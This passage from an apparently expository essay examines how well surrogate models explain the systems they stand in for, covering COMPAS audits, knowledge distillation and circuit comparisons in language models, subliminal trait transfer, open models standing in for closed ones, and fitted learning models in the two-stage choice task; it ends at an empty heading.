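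The first article also reported that COMPAS seemed to depend only weakly on criminal history, which would be odd for a risk score. Northpointe then pointed out that the formula counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they redid the calculation with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relation. So the dependence may have seemed weak partly because they had measured the input wrongly.

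### Comparing the score with what happened

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for cases like this, where the auditor can't send new queries to the original. It uses two surrogate-like models of the same readable type:

1. Fit a "mimic" model that predicts the original's scores from the available inputs.
2. Fit an "outcome" model that predicts from the same inputs what really happened, such as whether each person reoffended.
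3. Compare the two, input by input.

Both models are additive. Each has a separate curve for every input and predicts by adding the curves' heights, with extra terms for pairs of inputs if needed. Subtracting the outcome model's curve for age from the mimic's therefore shows where the score assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues estimated confidence intervals for these differences by refitting the models on many subsets of the data.

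They first tested the method on two models they could check it against. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, which gave 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point for each of two others. Using 126,457 stops with 40 recorded inputs, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and zero for everything else. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic's curves were flat for the other eight, including race and sex, even though some of those helped the outcome model predict shootings. In both cases the auditors had every input that mattered, so no correlated input had to stand in for a missing one.

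For COMPAS, the two models matched on how risk rises with the number of prior offences and how it varies with age between 20 and 70. But the mimic assigned black defendants more risk, and white defendants less, than the outcome model did. It also assigned women more risk than their outcomes warranted. Tan and colleagues caution that historical discrimination may have biased the outcomes themselves.

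The mimic matched COMPAS only roughly, with a typical error of about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. A linear model and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of data was probably not the main problem.

Tan and colleagues tested for another possible cause, missing inputs. Suppose COMPAS uses joblessness, joblessness predicts reoffending, and the auditor has no record of it. Then the mimic and the outcome model will tend to be wrong about the same people, so their errors will be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. Tan and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacked one or more important inputs. The test can miss an input that COMPAS uses but that doesn't predict reoffending, because leaving it out would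 increase only the mimic's errors.

Rudin and colleagues think that Tan and colleagues chose the right type of model but that the missing inputs make its curves unreliable. If unrecorded answers are correlated with age or race, the mimic's curve for that input will absorb part of their effect. This is a serious objection to reading the race curve as part of the COMPAS formula. It matters much less for the comparison with outcomes, which concerns whether the scores overstate one group's risk relative to another's. An auditor may want to know that two defendants with the same record can get different scores, whether the cause is race, employment or something else.

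### Must an explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses COMPAS in a general argument against surrogates. An explanation that was completely faithful to the original would equal it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong 10% of the time and users can't tell when, they can't trust it in any case it covers. Rudin would rather replace the original with a readable model, and reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS does.

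The first step is sound if a "faithful" surrogate must perform the same computation as the original. Matching every output is not enough, since the adding loop matches the formula program's outputs but computes them differently. The 90% in the example measures how often the surrogate and the original reach the same verdict, not how often they reach it for the same reasons. If the surrogate often reaches the original's verdict through the wrong input, the share of wrong explanations could be far above 10%.

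Rudin makes that point separately and considers it more important. A surrogate that performs almost identically to the original might use completely different features, and Rudin's example is ProPublica's regression. Better fidelity on the same data would not answer this objection, because it doesn't depend on any mismatch in outputs.

Some philosophers reply that science has always used models that are partly false. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, discusses the ideal gas law, which treats gas particles as if they never interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. On one influential view, such an idealization succeeds because it keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that don't. As Sullivan recounts, Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods like LIME are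 idealizations of this kind, since they simplify the original and pick out the inputs that made the difference.

That is a good answer to the claim that any falsehood ruins an explanation. A judge could get a rough idea of how COMPAS scores vary with age from a surrogate that is slightly wrong at every age. But Sullivan is less optimistic than Fleisher about existing methods, and finds that the leading ones often distort things that do make a difference. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This simplification exaggerated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped it.

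Substituting race for part of the age effect is the same sort of error. If the question is which variable raises a defendant's score, the choice of variable is the one thing the surrogate must not distort, so the idealization defence fails by its own standard. Physicists can also check what the gas law leaves out by adding terms for the interactions and seeing that they become vanishingly small, but nobody outside Northpointe and its customers could do the equivalent for COMPAS.

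Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* defends surrogates on more modest grounds. It compares short rule lists and small decision trees to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and need not resemble their targets closely. Such a surrogate gives a lay user a basic grasp of what the original does, and how well it represents the original depends partly on what the user needs it for. Páez says explicitly that the surrogate represents the original only at the computational level, meaning the function from inputs to outputs, and carries no information about the original's algorithm.

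This concedes the claim about internal steps but not the claim about inputs, since which inputs a function depends on is a fact about the function. However, when defendants' characteristics are correlated, approximating the function on real defendants doesn't establish which inputs it depends on. Páez advises including in a linear surrogate only features whose correlation with the target exceeds some threshold. This could make the problem worse, because race might well pass that threshold in Broward County. A surrogate built that way could still help a lawyer estimate a client's likely score, but it would be a poor basis for telling the client that the score was high because of race.

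Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that approximate explanations can advance science if researchers test the hypotheses they suggest. Oh sets proprietary systems aside, but the condition about testing applies to them too. Agencies that use COMPAS could easily run some of these tests if, as a Northpointe statement quoted by Rudin and colleagues says, they have full access to the variables and the scoring process. An agency could enter the same questionnaire twice, changing only the answer about employment, and compare the scores. If the score changed, employment would be an input, even if a regression on past defendants had suggested otherwise. The questionnaire has no question about race, so the agency would have to check which answers differ between black and white defendants, and how much each of those answers moves the score.

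## Distilled students and open models used in place of closed ones

The surrogates for COMPAS were simple enough to read. When the original is a large neural network, researchers often study another neural network in its place, either one trained to copy the original's outputs or an existing one that gives similar answers. A network is much harder to read than a linear model, but anyone who has its weights can intervene on its internal states, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

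The usual way to copy a model is knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network trains on the output probabilities of a "teacher". Companies mostly use it to get a smaller, cheaper model. Researchers have also distilled small networks from records of human choices and trained substitutes for single layers of a language model.

A network that chooses among several answers first computes a score, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

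pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

A higher temperature τ makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph logits of 4 for "wolf", 2 for "husky" and 0 for "teapot". At τ = 1 the probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at τ = 4 they are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. A student trained on the correct label would learn only that the photograph shows a wolf. The teacher's probabilities also let it learn that the photograph looks more like a husky than a teapot, and a higher temperature makes this easier.

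Training reduces the student's loss, which is

L = α L_label + (1 − α) L_match,  where L_match = −τ² Σⱼ tⱼ log sⱼ

Here tⱼ and sⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for answer j at temperature τ. L_match is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. L_label is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, and α sets the balance between L_match and L_label. The teacher's internal states don't appear in the loss, so training rewards any steps that reproduce the teacher's outputs.

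### Students that could have matched their teachers

The outputs often don't match either. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested students with the same design as their teachers, so a perfect copy was possible. When the teacher was a small network that read handwritten digits, students agreed with it on over 99% of test images. When it was a larger network that sorted photographs into 100 classes, agreement stayed below 80%, even with the largest number of training images tested.

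The students' predictions did not fully match their teachers' even on the images they trained on. In a simplified version of the experiment, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training did not reach them. When the student's starting weights were blended with the teacher's final weights, agreement rose to nearly 100% if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%. With a share of 25% or less, training led to a different solution.

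Stanton and colleagues also trained students on an independent teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Accurate networks usually agree whether or not one copied the other, so the agreement rate is weak evidence that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher.

### Simplified copies outside familiar inputs

Another way to get a surrogate is to simplify the original. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) does this with small transformers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head computes a "query" for the current token, compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and takes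 most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. MLP layers between the attention heads process each token separately.

The transformers learned to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues then compressed the keys and queries in one layer to as few as four dimensions. The compressed model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training, but it often differed on new patterns, where the original was still nearly perfect.

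Friedman and colleagues tried another simplification that erred in the opposite direction. They made the head take all its information from the single best-matching token. The simplified model behaved like the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only this surrogate would have expected the original to handle deeper nesting better than it did.

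Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code. When the models had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head left 75% of predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in languages the models had not trained on. More deeply nested Java code produced no such gap. They suggest that simplification keeps the most prominent information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and loses finer detail that matters only in harder cases. These surrogates kept nearly all of the original's weights, so even building a surrogate directly from the original doesn't guarantee that it will predict the original's behaviour off-distribution.

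### Circuits in teacher and student

*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compares the internals of GPT2, a language model with 12 layers, and DistilGPT2, a student with six. The task was to continue a number sequence hidden in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". Haskins and Adams looked for each model's circuit, the set of components that performs the task. To test a component, they replaced its activations with averages from scrambled sequences and measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number given. They kept the component if the reduction was at least 20%.

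| What the attention head does | Effect of disabling it in GPT2 | Effect in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves number information to the last token | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |
| Detects repeated elements | −28% | No counterpart found |

DistilGPT2 kept three of GPT2's four kinds of head but depended on each about twice as much. Someone who studied only DistilGPT2 would correctly identify these three roles in GPT2 but overestimate the damage from disabling any of them. DistilGPT2 also had no counterpart to the GPT2 MLP layer that pushes the answer towards repeating the last number, and one of its MLP layers seemed to do the work of two in GPT2.

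The positions of the three shared heads suggest why so much survived. They are head 4 of layer 4, head 11 of layer 7 and head 1 of layer 9 in GPT2, and head 4 of layer 2, head 11 of layer 3 and head 1 of layer 4 in DistilGPT2. Each layer has 12 heads in an arbitrary order, so if DistilGPT2 had developed its heads independently, all three head numbers would match with a probability of only 1 in 1,728. More likely, DistilGPT2 began training with copies of some of GPT2's layers. The head and the MLP layer that it lacks may come from layers that its builders left out. Haskins and Adams suggest instead that distillation discards components that matter less or do harm.

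They also propose a score for how well a student's components align with its teacher's:

A = average over matched pairs of [ S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|) ]

For each teacher component, the method finds the student component with the most similar activations. S is that similarity, and I_T and I_S are the effects of disabling the teacher and student components, each as a fraction of the largest such effect in its model. GPT2 and its student DistilGPT2 score 0.95, but GPT2 also scores 0.77 with DistilBERT, which isn't its student. BERT and its student DistilBERT score 0.89, even though DistilBERT on average slightly prefers the wrong number. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the student performs the task, let alone that it does so in the teacher's way.

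*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares the same GPT2 pair on two circuits that other researchers had already established in the teacher, which leaves less freedom to pick components that happen to match. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains the student to make its activations in chosen circuits resemble the teacher's. Because the training targets this resemblance, it is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, just as a good output fit is weak evidence after ordinary distillation. Interventions that weren't part of the training are still informative, and the study ran some on its students.

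### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a language model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
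2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune (train further) a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining replies, without the instruction.
4. Ask the copy for its favourite animal.

The copy names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found no such effect between models that had started training from different random weights, and they offered a mathematical explanation.

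In a simplified version, the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. For any input, a matrix J describes how small changes in the weights change the outputs, so the teacher's outputs change by Jd. A student that learns to match these outputs by reducing the squared error moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd. The dot product of this direction with d is |Jd|², which is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher's new weights, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. A student that started with different weights would have a different matrix, and the dot product could be negative. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also builds on the fact that the two networks have identical matrices at the start.

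In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked for the trait inside the models by measuring the average shift in activations that the instruction caused in the teacher and that fine-tuning caused in the student. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. For students trained on numbers from an uninstructed model, the similarity was only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along its average direction removed over half of the trait. When they removed the teacher's shift while the teacher generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Because they intervened on both models, these results are much better evidence of a shared internal state than a shared preference for cats is.

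The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it appeared when they fine-tuned the student with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights alone, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on giving the student the same general instructions in training and testing. One student named wolves 50% of the time with its usual instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

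Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got different results with smaller models. They produced the effect while training all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. In Pythia models, 97% of runs succeeded when teacher and student came from the same model, compared with 19% when their starting weights and the order of their training data both differed. Among successful runs, the median gain was 35 percentage points when they came from the same model and 0.8 when they didn't.

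These rates give a likelihood ratio of roughly five for the Pythia models, meaning that a success is about five times as probable if the two models are the same as if they differ in both respects. For the OLMo family, the rates are 86% and 37%, a ratio of just over two. When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead of the numbers it produced, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for same-model pairs, so a shared trait doesn't reliably show that two models have the same origin.

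### Whether shared origin implies shared insides

A shared origin is evidence that two models work similarly inside, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the models had already learned when they separated. Stanton and colleagues started some students from the weights their teacher had before any training. These students' activations were slightly more like the teacher's than those of students with unrelated starting weights, but they agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for the other students. The teacher's starting weights were random, so they gave the students little of what it later learned.

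Two fine-tuned copies of one language model both start with everything that model had learned, so the prior odds are good that they share a mechanism for adding numbers or tracking grammar, if the parent model had one. The odds are much lower for anything either copy learned later, which is often what an investigator wants to study. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a trait can pass between networks only if their internal structures match, and that this requires them to start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against the need for shared starting weights, but not against the idea that matching structures help.

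A successful transfer doesn't establish what the student acquired. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual experiments can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's preference for owls from one that has only become more inclined to mention them. Asking the student for its least favourite animal would help, because only the second kind of student would be more likely to answer "owl".

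### Four measures of surrogate fidelity

Most people who want to explain a closed model have no student of it, and use an open model that somebody trained separately. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far such a model can stand in for a closed one. They used questions with a fixed set of answers, because some companies let users see the probabilities a model gives to its likeliest next tokens. For a true-or-false question x, the log-odds are

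ℓ(x) = log P("true") − log P("false")

To find out how much a sentence matters, they delete it and ask again. The attribution of segment i is

Δℓ(x, i) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without i)

A positive attribution means that the segment pushed the model towards "true". Each measure of fidelity is an r², the squared correlation between two lists of numbers. It is 1 if a straight line predicts one list perfectly from the other, and 0 if a straight line is no help. With s for the surrogate and o for the original, the measures are:

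1. Prediction fidelity: r²(ℓₛ, ℓₒ)
2. Attribution fidelity: r²(Δℓₛ, Δℓₒ)
3. Mechanistic fidelity: r²(mₛ, mₒ), where m is an internal quantity, such as the attention each segment receives
4. Cross-level fidelity: r²(mₛ, Δℓₒ), which tests whether the surrogate's internal quantity predicts the original's attributions

Mechanistic fidelity requires the weights of both models, so nobody outside the company that owns a closed original can compute it, but cross-level fidelity requires only the surrogate's weights.

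Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main benchmark was BoolQ, which pairs a short passage with a true-or-false question. They deleted each segment of 3,270 prompts in turn, including the instruction sentences and the question, making 27,516 deletions in total. The median r² over all pairs of models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Across seven settings, which included other benchmarks and the deletion of single words, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. Deleting single words from BoolQ prompts reduced the median attribution fidelity to 0.168.

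Random variation between runs explains very little of the shortfall, since it would still have allowed an r² of at least 0.913 for every pair. Some of the agreement is unrelated to what the sentences say, because deleting the question moves almost any model away from its answer. Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among segments with the same position and role, in prompts where each model gave the same answer, and still got an r² of 0.175. With passage sentences alone, the r² was 0.404 for the real attributions and only 0.017 after shuffling, so the models' attributions do partly agree on which evidence matters.

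Whether the two models belonged to the same family made little difference. Median attribution fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across families, and prediction fidelity was slightly higher across families.

### Why attention agreed but explained so little

The open models attended to largely the same segments (median r² of 0.904), but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about another's attributions (median r² of 0.002).

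Two models can have the same attention weights and still use the text differently, because attention weights have no sign. Suppose a passage has one sentence that supports "true" and another that supports "false", and two models each give both sentences an attention weight of 0.3. Their attention agrees perfectly, but the weights don't show whether deleting a given sentence would raise or lower the log-odds of "true" in either model. This is because they only show where a head takes information from, and later steps determine how that information is used.

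Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention with the size of the attributions, ignoring their sign, and r² rose to 0.199 over all segments and 0.136 for passage sentences. Attention therefore carries only a little information about how much a sentence matters. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions and attributions resembled no other model's, attended to the same tokens as the larger ones. Similar attention is thus nearly as probable when two models use the evidence differently as when they use it alike, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

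The log-odds also have a simple geometry, which helps to locate the disagreement. They equal z·v, where z is the list of activations at the end of the network and v is the direction that separates "true" from "false". If a deletion changes z by Δz, then

Δℓ = Δz·v = |Δz| |v| cos(Δz, v)

The models agreed well on the size of the change, |Δz|, with a median r² of 0.843, but poorly on its alignment with v, with a median r² of 0.201. Much of the agreement on size arose because deleting an instruction changes every model's activations a great deal. On passage sentences, the r² for size fell to 0.599, but the size of the surrogate's change still predicted the size of another model's attribution fairly well, with an r² of 0.425. Some internal measurements are therefore more useful than attention.

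### Holding the correct answer fixed

Prediction fidelity looks high partly because the benchmark mixes questions whose right answer is "true" with questions whose right answer is "false". Suppose two models each give log-odds of about +5 on the first kind and −5 on the second, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. Their r² over all questions is (25/34)², or about 0.54, but among questions with the same right answer it is zero. The models agree on the answers but not on which questions are harder. Attributions are less affected, because subtracting one log-odds from another removes whatever the two have in common.

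Chlenski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison separately for each correct answer:

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows once the correct answer is fixed, and reverses when the comparison is also limited to cases where both models are right. The reversal is partly a selection effect, because keeping only correct answers limits how much the log-odds can vary. Still, the table is evidence against the simple reading that models agree on the answer but differ in how they reach it.

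Prediction fidelity remains useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs of models, prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity gave almost the same ranking (rank correlation 0.94). The ranking may not hold for interventions other than deleting sentences. On a harder benchmark, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the general instructions. The models' log-odds under the new instructions had an average r² of 0.48, but the shifts that the new instructions caused had an r² of only 0.09.

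### When Qwen explains GPT-4o

The averages don't show how much agreement varies between prompts. Chlenski and colleagues studied how well the open model Qwen 2.5-14B could explain GPT-4o. They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single passage sentence. In the top third, the most influential sentence was the same for both models 82% of the time, compared with 29% expected by chance and 63% from picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the remaining prompts, the two models matched 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when they would match.

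Calculating attribution fidelity requires deleting sentences from the closed model's prompts and measuring the effect. Anyone who has done this already knows which input sentences mattered, so a surrogate adds little to a claim about inputs, except perhaps to save money on further prompts. A surrogate would be more valuable for models that don't provide probabilities, such as the Claude and GPT-5 families, but Chlenski and colleagues had to leave these out because they couldn't check the result. It would also be valuable for claims about internal steps, which deleting sentences doesn't test.

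Qwen was also least helpful on errors it didn't share, where an auditor might most want an explanation. Chlenski and colleagues looked at questions, again within Qwen's top third, that a closed or remotely hosted model got wrong. The most influential sentence matched 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the model, when Qwen gave the same wrong answer, but only 40% to 49% of the time when Qwen answered correctly.

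## The two-stage task: a learning model fitted to people's choices

When the original is a person, the surrogate is often a small learning algorithm. Psychologists who study how people learn from rewards adjust the algorithm's parameters until it predicts a person's choices, then treat the fitted values as facts about that person.

Much of this work contrasts two kinds of learning. A model-free learner repeats whatever earned a reward and keeps no record of where its actions lead. A model-based learner has a mental map (the "model") of where each action leads, and uses it to work out which action is most likely to reach something valuable. Psychologists often identify model-free learning with habit and model-based learning with planning.

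Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which the two kinds of learner choose differently. Seventeen adults played 201 rounds each. Each round began with a choice between two symbols, call them A and B. Choosing A led to, say, a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time. For B the percentages were reversed. Each screen offered two options, and the chosen option either paid money or didn't. Each of the four options had its own chance of paying, which drifted between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning. They knew that each symbol led mainly to one screen, but had to find out which.

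### A reward after a rare transition

Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen, picks an option there and gets paid. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a payment. A model-based learner credits the blue screen and becomes more likely to switch to B, because B leads to that screen more often than A does.

To put numbers on this, let every option start with a value of 0.5, let a payment count as 1, and let the learning rate be 0.5, so that a value moves halfway towards each new result. The winning option on the blue screen rises to 0.75. In the simplest model-free version, A rises with it:

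Q_MF(A) = 0.75,  Q_MF(B) = 0.5

The model-based learner takes the best option on each screen and weights it by the chance of getting there:

Q_MB(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q_MB(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

Daw and colleagues' hybrid model runs both algorithms and mixes their values:

Q = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

A softmax then turns the mixed values into choice probabilities. The model is purely model-free when w is 0 and purely model-based when w is 1.

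| Paid after choosing A | Model-free lead of A over B | Model-based lead | Hybrid lead, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition (pink) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rare transition (blue) | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.11 |

The full model also includes λ. In the equations in Kool (2017), the model-free value of the first choice moves towards the value of the option picked on the second screen, then moves again when the result arrives. The parameter λ scales this second move, and is 1 in the example.

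### How researchers read w

Daw and colleagues first looked at how often players repeated their first choice. Model-free learning predicts that a payment makes repetition more likely after either kind of transition. Model-based learning predicts that a payment makes repetition more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. As a group, the players showed both patterns.

The fitted hybrid model gave a median w of 0.39, with the middle half of the players between 0.29 and 0.59. It also outperformed the purely model-free and purely model-based versions in most comparisons. Daw and colleagues concluded that people use both strategies. Researchers began using w to measure how much a person plans, and have since compared it between healthy people and psychiatric patients. The two-strategy interpretation is still in use. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues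 (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people learn to adjust how much they rely on each strategy to the demands of their environment.

The hybrid's output fidelity was modest. For the median player, its reported log-likelihood corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.60 for the choice the player made, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to randomness in the players' choices, but a fit this modest doesn't rule out other mechanisms.

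Brain scans seemed to provide independent support. Daw and colleagues scanned the players during the task and looked for reward prediction errors, the differences between the reward a learner expects and the reward it gets. They expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to reflect purely model-free errors. A mixture of model-free and model-based errors fitted the activity better, and the model-based share was larger in players with a higher w (r² = 0.28). Daw and colleagues thought this challenged the idea of a separate model-free system, and suggested that the two kinds of learning are more closely integrated.

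They also argued that the agreement between brain and behaviour helps rule out confounds specific to either analysis. But the agreement can't rule out an error common to both, because they calculated the prediction errors from the same two algorithms they had fitted to the choices. If neither algorithm describes the player, both analyses may be wrong.

### Planners with a wrong map

The main challenge to this reading began with a result that neither kind of learning could explain. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a blog post about their work, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare recall running a two-stage task in which rewards had negative effects. They decided that their players must have misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story. To their surprise, the signs of model-free learning disappeared.

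Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that a planner with a wrong model of the task can look like a hybrid. A 2018 poster of the same work, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes two simulated planners of this kind. One wrongly believed that choosing a particular first symbol halved the value of everything on the second screen. The other used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, as someone might if they thought rare transitions were flukes. Neither had any model-free component, but the standard analyses classified both as hybrids.

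The earlier example shows how this happens with the second planner. A payment on the pink screen raises the winning option from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives A a lead of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. (The first 0.4 is the difference between 70% and 30%.) A payment on the blue screen raises the option there only to 0.6, so B leads by just 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, a payment makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice, which is the supposed mark of model-free learning. A hybrid with a w of about 0.81 gives leads of about 0.13 and −0.03, in nearly the same ratio, and slightly less random choices would make up the difference in size. Fitted to these two kinds of round, the hybrid would therefore report that about a fifth of the planner's control was model-free, when none of it was. (Anyone inferring a person's goals from their choices has a similar difficulty, since a mistake in planning can look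 like a different aim.)

In the experiments, 45 people played one of two versions with a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. One version involved magic carpets and the other spaceships. The poster compares their estimates with those from two studies that used abstract instructions:

| Version | Players | Median w | Middle half of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daw and colleagues, abstract | 17 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
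| Later replication, abstract | 206 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 21 or 24 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 24 or 21 | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

(Accounts of the study differ on which story group was the larger.)

This is a large change, but it doesn't establish that the earlier players were planners with wrong maps. If people do mix two strategies, a clearer map should also raise w, because it makes planning easier. The comparison is also between separate studies, which may have differed in more than their instructions.

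The spaceship version allows a finer test because some of its opening displays looked different but meant the same thing. A simple model-free learner attaches value to a choice at a particular display, so a reward after one display should have little effect on the choice at another. Feher da Silva and Hare found effects of similar size whether or not the display changed. The players evidently understood what the displays meant, so the remaining effect of reward probably came from a mistaken idea of how the task worked.

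### Habits made of sequences

Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine had proposed another way for planning to look model-free. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, explain the idea with habits like tying one's shoes, where a person decides once and then carries out a fixed series of movements. In the two-stage task, a player could decide at the start to press "left, then left" whichever screen came up. The player then has six options, two single actions and four sequences.

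If this player presses left twice, passes through the unlikely screen and gets paid, the player learns that "left, then left" pays and does it again. A payment therefore makes the player more likely to repeat the first choice, whether the transition was common or rare, even though a planner selected the sequence by its expected result.

Morris and Cushman noticed that the explanation works only if players think of a round as ending in one of two states, "paid" or "not paid". They replaced the yes-or-no payment with amounts from −5 to 5. Defining the end states by amount would then take eleven states and 44 transition probabilities, so it is more plausible that players would remember which options they had taken. In simulations of that case, planners who used sequences no longer looked model-free.

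In two experiments, reward still affected whether people repeated their first choice, and people showed separate signs of using sequences. Morris and Cushman relied on the reward effect as the sign of model-free learning and concluded that people use both model-free learning and sequences. Their result is good evidence that sequences aren't the whole explanation, but it is weaker evidence for model-free learning, because a planner with a wrong map of the task can produce the same reward effect.

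### Replies and the brain data

The most direct reply to Feher da Silva and Hare is to fit planners with incorrect beliefs about the task alongside the usual models. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, did this with a simplified task that they gave to 204 people, some of them with obsessive-compulsive or other disorders. At first they told the players nothing about how the task worked. In the main version, 67 healthy volunteers began by repeating rewarded choices, and the type of transition had no detectable effect. After three sessions of 300 rounds, only ten of them measurably used model-based learning. When the experimenters explained the task, model-based control increased strongly. Three planners with incorrect beliefs fitted the choices made before the explanation worse than any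 of the traditional models.

This makes it likely that some people really learn in a model-free way when they don't know how a task works. It doesn't settle what people do after receiving instructions, as Daw and colleagues' players did. Three wrong maps are also a small sample of the possible ones.

Even in the first session, the volunteers pressed the second key faster after common transitions (399 milliseconds on average) than after rare ones (514). Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues infer that the motor system had learned to predict the transitions before the volunteers used them to choose. A model fitted only to the choices would not have revealed that knowledge.

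A preregistered replication of the magic-carpet experiment with 59 students in Madrid again found a mixture. Their average w was about 0.25 lower than in the original group, and excluding students who failed a comprehension question made no meaningful difference. For a second group of 59, the options stayed in fixed positions on the screen instead of swapping sides. In that group, reward had a somewhat larger effect on whether people repeated a choice, although w hardly changed. This suggests part of the apparent model-free learning is a habit of pressing a particular key. The claim that good instructions remove model-free behaviour altogether now looks too strong.

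The brain evidence has also become less secure. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023), by Feher da Silva, Hare and others, reports that flaws in the earlier analyses probably produced spurious results. More appropriate analyses found no evidence of model-free prediction errors in the ventral striatum. Instructions that led to more correct planning also reduced mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with the usual view that people fall back on model-free learning because planning takes effort. The null result in the ventral striatum removes some of the support for the two-system reading, but it can't rule out model-free learning elsewhere in the brain.

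### What recovery tests can't detect

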